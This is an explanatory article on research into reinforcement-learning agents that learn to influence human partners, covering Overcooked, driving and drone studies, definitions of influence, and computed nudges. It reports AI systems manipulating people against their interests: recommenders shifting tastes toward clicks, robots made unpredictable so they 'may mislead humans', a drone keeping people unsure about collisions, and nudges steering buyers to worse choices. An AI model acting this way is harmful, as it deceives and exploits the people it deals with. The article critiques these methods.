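# Training AI agents to influence people for the better, and the difficulty of saying what "better" means

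## What does it mean to train an agent to influence people?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Its best-known successes came in games, driving and robotics, but researchers also use it for systems that aim to change or support what people do. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems in this work, lists adaptive interventions in healthcare, tutoring software, recommender systems, online marketplaces and robots that work beside humans.

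For example, in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a program to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, make soup from onions or tomatoes, plate it and deliver it. In one round, while its human partner was carrying an onion, the program set a plate on the counter near the partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion, took the plate and plated the soup. This was the better division of labour because the partner was better placed to deliver the soup, and the researchers had changed the scoring so that soups delivered by the human counted double.

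The program in this kitchen is the *agent*. At each step it picks one of six *actions*: stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever it is facing. The score it earns is the *reward*, and a *reward function* is the rule that assigns the score to situations and actions. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, such as "when the soup is nearly done and the partner is close to the delivery point, put a plate within reach". Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

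R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H,

where H, the *horizon*, is the number of steps ahead over which training counts reward. Many methods, including the one Hong and colleagues used, also shrink later rewards by a constant factor, so that distant points weigh less than near ones.

An agent's ability to influence people depends heavily on its horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. Moving a plate earns nothing right away, and the points arrive many steps later, when someone delivers the soup. If training counted only the next step's reward, moving the plate would score no better than standing still. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an agent whose horizon is shorter than N steps cannot, during training, influence people in any way that takes N steps or more. They also warn that an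 agent with a short horizon can still do harm, since clickbait works in a single step.

### The person as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning divides the world into the agent and its environment. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018) counts anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes even a robot's own motors. By this rule, a human partner is also part of the environment. The training procedure treats the partner reaching for a plate the same way it treats the soup coming to a boil, as an event that tends to follow certain actions in certain situations.

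A line of probability makes this explicit. Let s be the present situation, a the agent's action, h the person's reaction and s′ the situation that results. Then

p(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ p(h | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, h).

The right-hand side separates the person's reaction from its physical consequences. The basic training procedure needs only the left-hand side, which combines them. If an action makes the person more likely to react in a way that increases the agent's reward, the action's expected reward rises, and training favours it for that reason alone.

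So an agent can learn to influence people even when nobody asked it to. The cooking game isn't quite a pure example, because the double points favoured deliveries by the human. But the researchers never rewarded the agent for moving a plate, and when they checked the recorded games between people from which it had learned, they found parts of the manoeuvre but never the whole. Reinforcement learning is meant to work this way. A reward specifies, in the textbook's phrase, "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and the agent may learn to achieve it by influencing another person's decisions.

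Recommender systems are a purer case, because an engineer could write the reward function without thinking about anybody's tastes. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that to score well, such a system must implicitly model how users' preferences change over time, since those changes are part of its environment. The system may get more reward by moving users towards tastes that bring more clicks later.

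Some researchers reward influence directly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) summarises a 2019 method by Jaques and colleagues that rewards each artificial agent according to the size of its causal effect on what the other agents do, whether or not the effect helps anyone.

### Nudges

The plate on the counter resembles what behavioural economists call a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in a 2008 book. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) quotes their definition from the revised edition. By that definition, a nudge changes the setting of a choice in a way that predictably affects behaviour. It forbids no option, leaves economic incentives roughly as they were, and must be "easy and cheap to avoid".

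Pension enrolment is an everyday example. Many employees never join a retirement plan if they have to fill in a form to do so. Far more save if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out, even though the options and financial terms are the same. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites a 2001 finding by Madrian and Shea that automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%.

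By this definition the plate was a nudge, because the partner could have ignored it and it changed nobody's points. In another of the game's kitchens, the agent learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, which were worth more. This was influence but not a nudge, because blocking the way temporarily removes an option. Nothing in the reward distinguished the two methods. An agent trained only on points will use whichever brings more points, so a designer who wants only nudges has to build in that restriction.

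### Two definitions of influence

Influence, broadly, is a change in a person's actions, beliefs or preferences compared with what would have happened without the agent. Measuring it, or writing it into an algorithm, requires specifying which changes count and what to compare them with. Two recent definitions do this quite differently.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, start from a robot with some initial policy and a person with some baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

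- the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy;
- the person, when dealing with the new policy, follows a policy different from the baseline.

Their running example is a self-driving car whose task is to keep a nearby driver at a safe speed. When the driver speeds in the left lane, the car merges in front, the driver slows down, and the car's reward rises. People alter their behaviour around robots in all sorts of ways, and the researchers included the reward condition to exclude changes that do nothing for the robot's task.

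Carroll and colleagues look at how people evaluate things, and leave the agent's gain out of it. They give each person a *cognitive state*, which covers whatever determines how that person evaluates an outcome at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over an interaction the person passes through a sequence of such states. Some sequences are likelier than others even if the agent does nothing at all, and that spread of probabilities is the *inaction baseline*. A policy π influences the person if

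P(sequence of cognitive states | π) ≠ P(sequence of cognitive states | inaction).

Any departure counts, however small, in whichever direction, and whether or not a designer intended it.

The plate example shows how much the definitions differ. For Sagheb and colleagues, the agent influenced its partner because the partner acted differently and the agent's reward went up. For Carroll and colleagues, it depends on what happened in the partner's mind. A partner who valued each soup as before and only noticed a handy plate was not influenced. Conversely, a chatbot that leaves its users a little gloomier without raising its own score influences them if influence is measured against the inaction baseline, but not if it is measured by the robot's reward.

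A driving experiment by Sagheb and colleagues exposes another gap. In it, 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met a self-driving car 36 times. The car planned its moves on the assumption that drivers always respond in the same way. At first people tended to yield. Over time they learned to pass the car or keep out of its way, and the researchers recorded this as a loss of influence. That is right in the sense that the car could no longer slow anyone down. But the car had also changed how these people drove, and someone studying how such cars affect traffic would surely want to include that change.

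The inaction baseline is difficult to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues concede. A news feed, for example, has to show its posts in some order, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Inaction may also be the wrong comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, measured against a reference policy that depends on the setting. The reference is minimal intervention in some settings, but in education it may be a human tutor. Good teaching software has an enormous influence on a pupil compared with inaction, but it might have hardly any compared with a good tutor.

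### Where "beneficial" comes in

Neither definition mentions the person's good. In the driving experiment the two sides' interests were close to opposite. The car's reward was

−(speed of the human's car) − 10 for a collision,

while the drivers earned points for making progress along the road, staying on it and avoiding crashes. Collisions aside, the car gained exactly when the driver slowed down. Every success in influencing the drivers tended to cost them points, and it was influence all the same. The designers of *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) go further: their robots steer people into situations where their next moves give away what they are after, and the robots do this to opponents as well as to partners. A teammate may well be glad to be understood sooner, but an opponent has little reason to be.

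The inaction baseline also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A therapy chatbot that helps someone out of a destructive habit of thought changes that person's evaluations, and so does a feed that draws someone into a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues do not treat influence as bad in itself, and they note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A designer who wants beneficial influence therefore has to add a standard for judging which outcomes are better.

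In the cooking game, "better" meant a higher score. Hong and colleagues describe human play as "suboptimal", but they had changed the scoring so that people who played by the ordinary rules would do badly. The partner with the onion may have been playing well by those ordinary rules. The agent had learned to influence that partner to do a different job because the new scoring favoured it. The researchers call this kind of influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but an agent with the wrong objective can improve its score while making people worse off.

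### Clear and contested goals

How hard it is to choose a standard depends on the goal. A goal is *clear* if everyone concerned would rank the outcomes the same way, both before and after the influence. Otherwise it is *contested*, either because people would rank the outcomes differently from each other or because one person's ranking would change over time.

The goal in the soup example is clear. Both cooks are playing for points, and a partner who later learned why the plate had appeared would presumably still prefer the higher score. Carroll and colleagues imagine a case where the goal is contested. A woman named Alice asks her AI assistant, for health reasons, to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier instruction or her current one, and there is no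 agreed score for choosing between them, even though both came from the same person.

People also disagree with each other about what counts as better. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, either toward a white, male, Eurocentric outlook or toward a "woke" one. They were objecting to advocacy, so their complaint probably doesn't apply to a plate on a counter. But these respondents share no ranking of outcomes that could be used to train an agent to improve people's political opinions.

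Carroll and colleagues drew this distinction when separating their problem from earlier work. They wrote that others had already trained AI systems to influence people beneficially in settings with "unambiguous notions of optimality", and cited four examples, including the cooking-game study. They studied how to choose a notion of optimality when the person's standards can change, perhaps for legitimate reasons. They formally define a situation as ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. The standards therefore don't have to rank every option identically for a situation to be unambiguous. If two versions of Alice agreed on the best dinner but disagreed about the second-best, the assistant would still have an obvious choice.

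A clear goal does not guarantee a good reward function. In the textbook's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game. Rewarding steps walked has the same weakness, since steps are only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for health. An agent that maximises steps could urge a user with a sprained ankle to keep walking. Everyone can agree that this is a mistake, and a better measure would help correct it, but it would not settle Alice's case. Carroll and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of what a person would want in every cognitive state, and still had to decide which of those wants the assistant should serve.

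## How does an agent learn to steer a partner it does not control?

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, an agent chooses only its own actions, so it can change what a partner does only through the partner's reaction. That reaction is the term p(h | s, a) in the formula that treated the person as part of the environment. Methods for modeling it differ mainly in how much they let the way the partner reacts change. The earliest method covered here treats it as fixed, while later ones let it change between meetings, within a single game, or slowly as the person gets to know the agent.

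### Planning for a driver's reply

One way is to write down a model of the person and plan with it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) did this for a self-driving car. Such cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way, so a car that needed to change lanes would wait and merge behind. The researchers assumed instead that the human driver also has a reward function and picks the best reply to whatever the car does. Write u for the car's planned sequence of actions and v for the driver's. The car then solves two nested problems:

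v*(u) = the v that maximises R_driver(u, v)

u* = the u that maximises R_car(u, v*(u)).

The first line predicts how the driver would respond to a candidate plan, and the second compares plans by the reward the car would get after that response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. If the first line predicts that the driver will brake, merging in front becomes a good plan, and Sadigh and colleagues show the car making this merge on their poster.

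The planner also produced moves that nobody had programmed as signals. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that real drivers responded as planned.

This approach depends on its model of the driver. The overview *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* says the group learned such models by imitation. That is reasonable for driving, where most people want to get along the road without crashing, but it is harder to say what a distracted cook wants. The planner's model also predicts the same response to the same move every time, so it cannot represent a driver who has learned from earlier encounters with the car.

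### Rewarding the agent across many meetings

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) dropped the hand-written model and let the partner change over repeated meetings with the agent. During each meeting the partner follows one *latent strategy*, such as "follow the car" or "overtake it", and may switch before the next meeting in response to what happened. The agent never observes the strategy, only situations, its own actions and its rewards.

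Their method is called LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. An *encoder*, which is a neural network, takes the record of the previous meeting, τᵢ₋₁, and turns it into eight numbers, zᵢ, that stand for the strategy the partner will follow in meeting i. Nobody can tell the encoder what the right eight numbers are, because nobody has labelled the partner's strategies. So the researchers trained it together with a second network, the *decoder*, which uses zᵢ to reconstruct what then took place. The two networks maximise

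Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = encoder(τᵢ₋₁).

Here i counts meetings, starting with the second, and t counts steps within a meeting. The agent was in situation sₜ and took action aₜ. The term p(…) is the probability the decoder gave to the situation and reward that actually followed. When the partner's strategy affects what happens, the decoder can predict well only if zᵢ contains information about that strategy. The encoder therefore learns to forecast the partner's strategy in each meeting from the previous meeting alone.

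The policy receives the forecast along with the current situation, and training looks for the policy that maximises

Σᵢ γⁱ · E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ].

The inner sum is the reward from one meeting. It depends on zᵢ because some strategies are easier for the agent to deal with than others. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later meetings count for less. The outer sum makes influence worthwhile because it includes the reward from later meetings. For example, training favours an action that slightly lowers the agent's reward in this meeting but leaves the partner with a strategy that brings more reward in the next five. Unlike the method of Jaques and colleagues, this one gives no bonus for having an effect on the partner.

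Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the outer sum, which forecast the partner's strategy in the same way but maximised only the reward of the current meeting. In a simulated chase, the target sat on a circle and moved one way round if the agent had ended the last round inside the circle, and the other way if it had ended outside. The short-sighted version went straight to the target wherever it had moved. Full LILI alternately stopped short and overshot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, so the agent did not have to travel far to reach it.

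The main test was air hockey between two robot arms, in which the learning robot blocked shots from the other. The shooter aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had just been, and never in the same direction twice in a row. A block earned one point, or two if it was on the left. Apart from a small penalty for being far from the puck, a perfect blocker would average 1.33 points per shot if the shots were spread evenly, but 1.5 if it could get the shooter to alternate between left and middle.

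A blocker moving at random stopped 18% of shots. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not model the partner, stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, mostly by guarding one side. LILI stopped 91%. Against a short-sighted version of LILI, the shooter spread its shots evenly over the three directions. Against the full version, it shot left 41% of the time, out of a maximum of 50% allowed by its own rule. LILI's average reward was 1.15 points, compared with 1.0 for the short-sighted version.

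The partner in this test was a robot following a rule that fits in a small table. One human expert also played, practising for ten minutes and then taking 40 shots against each of two blockers. Soft actor-critic stopped 18 shots and the short-sighted version of LILI stopped 29. The expert never faced the version trained to influence. Xie and colleagues had intended to test it on people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human's shots were slightly off. The experiment therefore gives some evidence, from one person, that forecasting a person's strategy helps, and evidence of influence only over a robot.

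In their simulations, Xie and colleagues also made the target react to a majority of the last N rounds instead of only the last one. LILI's advantage shrank as N grew, and at N = 11 LILI did about as well as soft actor-critic. The researchers expect people to react mostly to recent events, so they think small values of N are realistic. A commuter who has formed an opinion of self-driving cars over a month might not fit that assumption.

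### Aiming for where the partner ends up

The discount γ limits how patient an agent can be. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) replaced the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an unlimited future:

ρ = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T].

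This average, ρ, depends only on the reward the agent earns once all the learners have settled into a lasting pattern, which may be a single way of playing or a repeating cycle. Any finite stretch of bad results has no effect on it. Training on ρ therefore favours behaviour that leads the others to settle into a pattern that is good for the agent.

In one small game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They get nothing if their choices differ, but one prefers that both pick Bach and the other that both pick Stravinsky. Kim and colleagues paired their agent, which did better with Bach, with a simple learner that kept a running estimate of the value of each choice and started out favouring Stravinsky. The agent kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the learner's estimate for Stravinsky fell far enough that it switched. After that, the agent earned 2 points a round. LILI often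 settled on Stravinsky, because the discounted gain from holding out was smaller than the reward lost while doing so. Raising the discount factor γ towards 1 did not solve the problem, because LILI's training then became unstable.

In a simulated sumo match, where each robot tried to push the other out of a ring, the new agent won 60.6% of its bouts against LILI. All the partners in these experiments were programs that kept learning throughout the game. But people can get annoyed, guess what is happening and hold out themselves, or leave. The average in the formula is also unaffected by how long the agent holds out. Kim and colleagues' practical algorithm reduces this problem by giving some weight to the rewards earned along the way, but they did not test whether a human partner would put up with the agent holding out.

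### Learning from recorded games

Kim and colleagues' agent and LILI both learned by playing repeatedly with their partners. That is easy with simulated partners but hard with people, and in some settings it is dangerous. A designer could train against a simulated person instead, but would have to write down all the ways people misjudge, forget and get distracted. Hong and colleagues avoided both problems by using *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy entirely from recordings, in this case of pairs of people playing the cooking game with each other.

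No recording showed the whole plate manoeuvre, so the agent could not simply copy it. According to Hong and colleagues, the agent joined pieces of different games. In one game, a player picks up a plate by mistake, puts it down on a counter and goes to get onions, with no useful result. In another, a player who happens to have a plate beside them stops what they were doing to plate and deliver the soup.

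The agent joins these pieces through a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. Training goes through the recorded steps and moves each estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

the reward received at that step plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the situation that came next. Suppose a delivery is worth 2 points and comes ten steps after a plate has ended up within the partner's reach. With the researchers' discount of 0.99 per step, and a partner who always takes the plate, the second game makes that situation worth about 2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 points. The first game contains an action that led to the same kind of situation. Its estimate therefore rises too, even though the player who made the mistake gained nothing by it.

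This works only if the program represents the two situations similarly. The researchers described each moment of the game with 64 numerical features chosen by hand, mostly distances from the agent to things such as the other player, the nearest plate and the pot. A plate near a partner in one game then resembles a plate near a partner in another, even if the rest of the kitchen differs.

An agent can also learn a task from recordings of players who were not attempting it. Each recorded step includes what happened, so the researchers could recalculate its reward under new scoring. They used games played under the ordinary rules to train an agent for a game in which deliveries by the human, or soups made only of tomatoes, counted double.

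There is a well-known danger in learning from recordings. Some actions hardly ever appear in them, so their estimated values are little more than guesses, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick whichever guess is too high. An agent that could practise would try the action, be disappointed and correct the estimate. An offline agent never finds out. Hong and colleagues therefore used *conservative Q-learning*, an existing method that adds a penalty to the usual training error:

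error = average of [Q(s, a) − (r + γ · Q(s′, a′))]² + α · average of [log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The first part fits the estimates to the recordings as before. In the second part, a is the action the recorded player took, b runs over all six possible actions, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The expression log Σ exp is a smooth approximation of the maximum. If an action missing from the recording has an estimate of 5 and the other five, including the recorded one, have estimates of 0, the penalty is about 5.03. If the recorded action has the 5, the penalty is only about 0.03. Training therefore lowers high estimates that the data do not support. The penalty still allows new combinations such as the plate manoeuvre, because each step of it appears somewhere in the recordings.

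In the recordings, people with a plate beside them tended to pick it up. They might have done so for another reason not captured in the 64 numbers, such as having already decided to plate the soup. Only a test with live partners can show whether putting the plate there causes people to pick it up.

### The first test with people

For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues collected 20 games of 1,200 steps in which both players followed the ordinary scoring. They added 5 games of the same length in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know this, so the two got in each other's way and produced a wider variety of situations.

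The researchers compared their agent with three others. One imitated all the recorded play, and another imitated only the 10 highest-scoring games. The third, Fictitious Co-Play, had the advantage of training with a population of artificial partners inside a simulator of the game, which the others lacked. Ten people then played with the agents in two kitchens, and the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method.

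The offline agent had the highest average score in every condition, under both the ordinary and the new scoring. Its lead was larger under the new scoring, as expected, because an imitator can hardly do better than the people it copies, and those people had been playing for a different goal. Fictitious Co-Play had practised with partners that did not make the same mistakes as people.

A higher team score could mean only that the agent was a better cook. To show that the people had changed as well, the researchers compared the first 100 steps of each game with the last 100 and found a large rise in reward. This is weak evidence, because no team can deliver a soup until someone has filled the pot, waited for it to cook and plated it, so scores would probably rise over a game with any competent partner. The recorded plate manoeuvre is only one example, but it is more convincing because it shows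 the partner dropping the onion and taking the plate.

### Adding the partner's strategy

An agent that sees only the current moment can't tell a partner who is heading for the onions from one who has just decided against them. In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave their agent an estimate of the partner's latent strategy, much as in LILI, except that the agent learned entirely from recordings and the partner's strategy could change during a game.

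The encoder looked at the last four situations and produced eight numbers, z. Training it to reconstruct the whole next situation, as LILI does, turned out to be wasteful, because in this game the partner's strategy affects little besides where the partner is standing. A simpler decoder learned to predict the partner's next action from z alone. The training objective was

(how well z predicts what comes next) − (how far z has moved from the previous step's estimate).

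The second term keeps the estimate from jumping whenever the partner takes an odd step. The researchers then fed z into both the Q-function and the policy, and left the rest of conservative Q-learning unchanged.

This experiment used two new kitchens, open enough for players to block each other, and doubled the value of all-tomato soups. The researchers recorded people playing 20 games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. They told the player in the agent's role about the tomato bonus and told the other player only that they were missing some information, which encouraged the informed player to try to influence the other. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can learn when to use a way of influencing someone and when to stop, whereas the first tested whether it could invent one. The onion-blocking described earlier comes from this experiment, and the agent went back to its own work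 once the partner had turned away.

The same 10 people played 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The comparison now included an imitator, the offline agent from the first experiment, an offline version of LILI, and a "memory" agent that received the recent history directly but was not separately trained to summarise it as a strategy. Both the memory agent and the new one did much better than the two that saw only the present moment. The new agent also beat the offline LILI and clearly beat the memory agent, although the memory agent had the same information. The researchers suspect that a network learns more easily if predicting the partner and choosing a response are separate tasks.

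As a control, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever anyone else did. With this partner, all the agents scored about the same. The new agent's advantage therefore depended on having a partner whose behaviour could vary. If it had only been quicker at chopping and carrying, it would have scored higher here too.

The researchers conclude that the agent changed its human partners' behaviour. The control supports this but is also consistent with another explanation. An agent that can predict its partner's next move can also score more by adapting to it. For example, if the partner is on the way to the pot, the agent can fetch a plate. Adapting in this way doesn't change the partner's behaviour, and it would bring no advantage with a partner that follows a fixed script. Counting how many onions and tomatoes people picked up with each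 agent would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The study had only ten participants. Each condition had thirty games, an average of three per person, and games played by the same person are not independent. The participants also played with many different agents, so what they learned with one could carry over to the next. The results make it plausible that an agent can use recordings of ordinary play to find ways of influencing live partners, and that these sometimes work. But they don't show how large the effect would be with other people, or how many partners would go along with it. Hong and colleagues also note that the game is much simpler than real collaboration, and they had not yet built one agent that both invents new moves and tracks its partner's strategy.

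A game of 400 steps is also short. Someone who finds the way to the onions blocked may well turn to the tomatoes at first, but after many games they might walk round the other side instead.

### People learn too

This happened in the driving experiment described earlier, where people online and in a simulator learned to get past a self-driving car that used the leader-follower planning of Sadigh and colleagues. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported the result. The simulator drivers practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so the later change was probably not just better driving. The change was also quick, since each driver met the car only 12 times on each type of road. Online, yielding clearly declined on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where hardly anyone had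 yielded in the first place.

Once people can predict a move, they can plan around it. The researchers' first remedy was to make the robot harder to predict, and they tried three ways of doing so. One added random noise to the robot's actions. Another rewarded it for taking paths unlike those it had taken before. The third, which did best with most of the simulated drivers, worked on what the person believes. It assumes that the person is trying to work out whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision, and updates a belief b about this after each encounter. The robot's reward becomes

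(reward for the task) + λ · entropy(b′),

where b′ is the belief the person will hold at the next encounter. Entropy measures uncertainty, and with two possibilities it is highest when the person thinks both equally likely. The number λ sets how much the robot gives up on its task to keep the person guessing.

They tested this third version with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. Each person crossed paths with the drone 25 times while it used ordinary leader-follower planning and 25 times while it used the third version. With ordinary planning, the drone always backed off once the person came within a certain distance. With the third version, it switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was very close.

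The ordinary drone spent significantly more time flying backwards than the erratic one, which the researchers read as a sign that it had less influence. The study therefore shows that people gave way more to the erratic drone, but part of the difference may be mechanical, because a drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off will spend less time backing off even if people move the same way. People also seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the ordinary drone. The difference between the first 8 and the last 8 crossings was not statistically significant (p = .09), so this is only a hint that influence fades over time.

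Sagheb and colleagues built a more general remedy in their 2025 framework. They describe the person at two levels. The latent strategy z, say "defensive" or "aggressive", determines what the person does now. A second set of hidden numbers, φ, describes the rule by which z changes. In simplified form:

person's action = π(s, z)

next z = g(s, actions, z, φ)

next φ = k(s, actions, φ).

For a new driver, φ might stand for the rule "if the car merges in front of me, slow down", and after a few weeks for "if the car is about to merge, speed up". According to Sagheb and colleagues, methods such as LILI and the cooking agent learn how z changes but treat φ as fixed, so they have to start again when the person's way of responding shifts. The new robot keeps a range of guesses about both z and φ, updates them as it watches the person, and chooses actions for their effect on future encounters as well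 as this one. This sometimes leads it to hold back, as when the car in the researchers' example stops merging in front of a driver because it predicts that another merge would only provoke the driver to dodge it.

This problem can rarely be solved exactly, so the researchers used an approximate solver that samples possible futures. They tested three cars with 20 drivers in a simulator: one used ordinary leader-follower planning, one used the same planning with added noise, and one used the new method. Each person drove 30 times with each car on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, 180 drives in all. Early on, all three cars got people to slow down or yield. By the end, people had found ways to avoid being influenced by the first two, but the new car still slowed them on the highway and crossed the intersection ahead of them. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection than either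 of the others. On the highway, its collision rate was about the same as that of the car with added noise.

The statistical tests on driving make the evidence look stronger than it is. They have 599 degrees of freedom, which implies that 600 drives were counted as separate observations, although they came from only 20 people, most of them young men from one university. The direction of the result is probably right for these drivers. But each driver's 30 simulator drives fall well short of the months of commuting that the researchers have in mind, and the framework has so far been tested with only one person at a time.

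More troublingly, drivers said in a questionnaire that the new car was harder to predict than the other two, including the one with deliberate noise, and that they had to change their own driving more. Sagheb and colleagues treat this as a sign of success, since a driver who can't foresee the car's moves can't plan around them. In the 2022 paper they acknowledge that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions and that they propose the opposite, so that robots "may mislead humans" to maintain influence. The drone kept people uncertain about whether it would avoid hitting them.

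This removes a protection that people had by accident. The drivers who learned to get past the first car earned more points by doing so, and a robot that prevents such learning can keep acting against someone's interests for much longer. Sagheb and colleagues (2025) warn that unregulated influence can harm people, for example by making drivers more aggressive, and present their framework as a way to control it. But the framework maximises the robot's reward, so how well it prevents harm depends on what that reward measures.

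Influence might not fade in the same way when it helps the person. A cook who has learned that a plate on the counter means more points has no reason to start ignoring it. Neither group tested this. Sagheb and colleagues followed people over many encounters with robots, but the robots were competing with them on the road or in a room. Hong and colleagues studied partners on the same team but did not measure whether the influence lasted from one game to the next.

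## Can the best nudge be computed?

The cooking agent found its plate manoeuvre by searching through recorded games, without a theory of why a partner would reach for a nearby plate. Another approach is to start from a theory of how people decide and calculate which way of presenting a choice will help them most. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) proposed this in *Optimal nudging* because designers usually look for nudges by intuition and often can't predict a nudge's effect without trying it.

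### A person who stops looking

Their theory, resource-rational analysis, assumes that people make near-optimal use of limited time and attention. Someone comparing two phone contracts could read every clause of both, but reading takes effort, and at some point the next clause is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth reading. A person who stops there can choose the worse contract without having reasoned badly.

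In the model, the person begins with a guess about each unknown value. Each look costs something and replaces one guess with the true value. When the person stops looking, they take the option that then seems best, and their result is

(value of the chosen option) − (total cost of the looks).

Working out the ideal moment to stop takes a lot of computation, so Callaway and colleagues used a simpler rule. Their modelled person considers one look at a time, as if they had to choose immediately afterwards, and takes look c only if

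E[value of the best-looking option after c] − (value of the best-looking option now) > cost of c.

The left-hand side is positive only if the look might change the choice. The researchers cite earlier work in which this rule explained people's behaviour in a similar task nearly as well as the ideal rule did.

### Revealing one value

Suppose there are two options. The left one is worth 8 points plus a hidden amount x, and the right one is worth the sum of two hidden amounts, y and z. Each hidden amount is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10, and uncovering one carries a 2-point penalty.

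Before the modelled person uncovers anything, the left option is worth 13 points on average and the right one 10. Uncovering y would change the choice only if it turned out to be 10, which would raise the right option to 15, or 2 more than the left. That happens one time in three, so the look is worth about 0.67 points, less than it costs. The same is true of z and of x, though for x only a 0 would change the choice. The person therefore takes the left option without uncovering anything.

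Now suppose that x = 5, y = 10 and z = 5. The left option is worth 13 points and the right one 15, so the person loses 2 points by not looking. A designer who knows the hidden amounts can uncover one of them for free. Showing x or z would change nothing, because each is what the person expected. The best nudge is to reveal y, which raises the right option's expected value to 15. Any further look is then worth only 1 point, so the person stops there, takes the right option and gains 2 points.

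A rule of thumb such as "show the most extreme value" would also have picked y. But if all three amounts were 10, they would tie under that rule. The left option would then pay 18 and the right 20, and showing x would only strengthen the person's preference for the left.

The full method does this on a larger scale. The designer lists the permitted changes. A program then predicts what the modelled person would do after each one and keeps the change with the highest score.

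The designer also decides what the score measures. Callaway and colleagues write down three possibilities: the payoff of the person's choice, that payoff minus the penalty for looking, and the probability that the person picks one particular option, such as registering as an organ donor. The last can work against the person. For example, let x = 10, y = 10 and z = 0, so that the left option is worth 18 points and the right one 10. Without a nudge, the person takes the left option. A seller who wants to sell the right one can show them y. They now expect 15 points from the right option, so they take it and get 10, which is 8 fewer than they would have got without the nudge, even though the information was true.

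This works because the person treats the revealed value as if it had turned up by chance. A more suspicious person would wonder why the seller had shown them y rather than z. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of reasoning about the designer's motives.

### Computed nudges against simpler ones

To test the method, the researchers recruited 150 people online for a game with six options, each with three possible payouts. The colour of a ball drawn from a simulated lottery machine decided which payout the chosen option gave, and players could see how many balls there were of each colour. Some payouts were visible from the start, and players normally had to give up between 1 and 4 points to uncover each of the others.

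In every game, the researchers reduced the points needed to uncover some payouts, by 6 points in total. In half of the games, their program chose where to make the reductions, aiming for the highest payoff after subtracting the points spent uncovering payouts. In the other half, the researchers took 2 points off each of three payouts picked at random. Players averaged 89.66 points with the program's reductions and 81.55 with the random ones. Of the 8.11-point difference, 7.60 came from better choices and 0.51 from spending fewer points to uncover payouts.

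Random discounts are easy to beat, since many of them fall on payouts that hardly matter. The program also had access to all the hidden payouts. A designer with the same access, and with points as the agreed goal, could have put a star next to the best option. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of whether the model of the person predicts well enough where a discount will lead someone.

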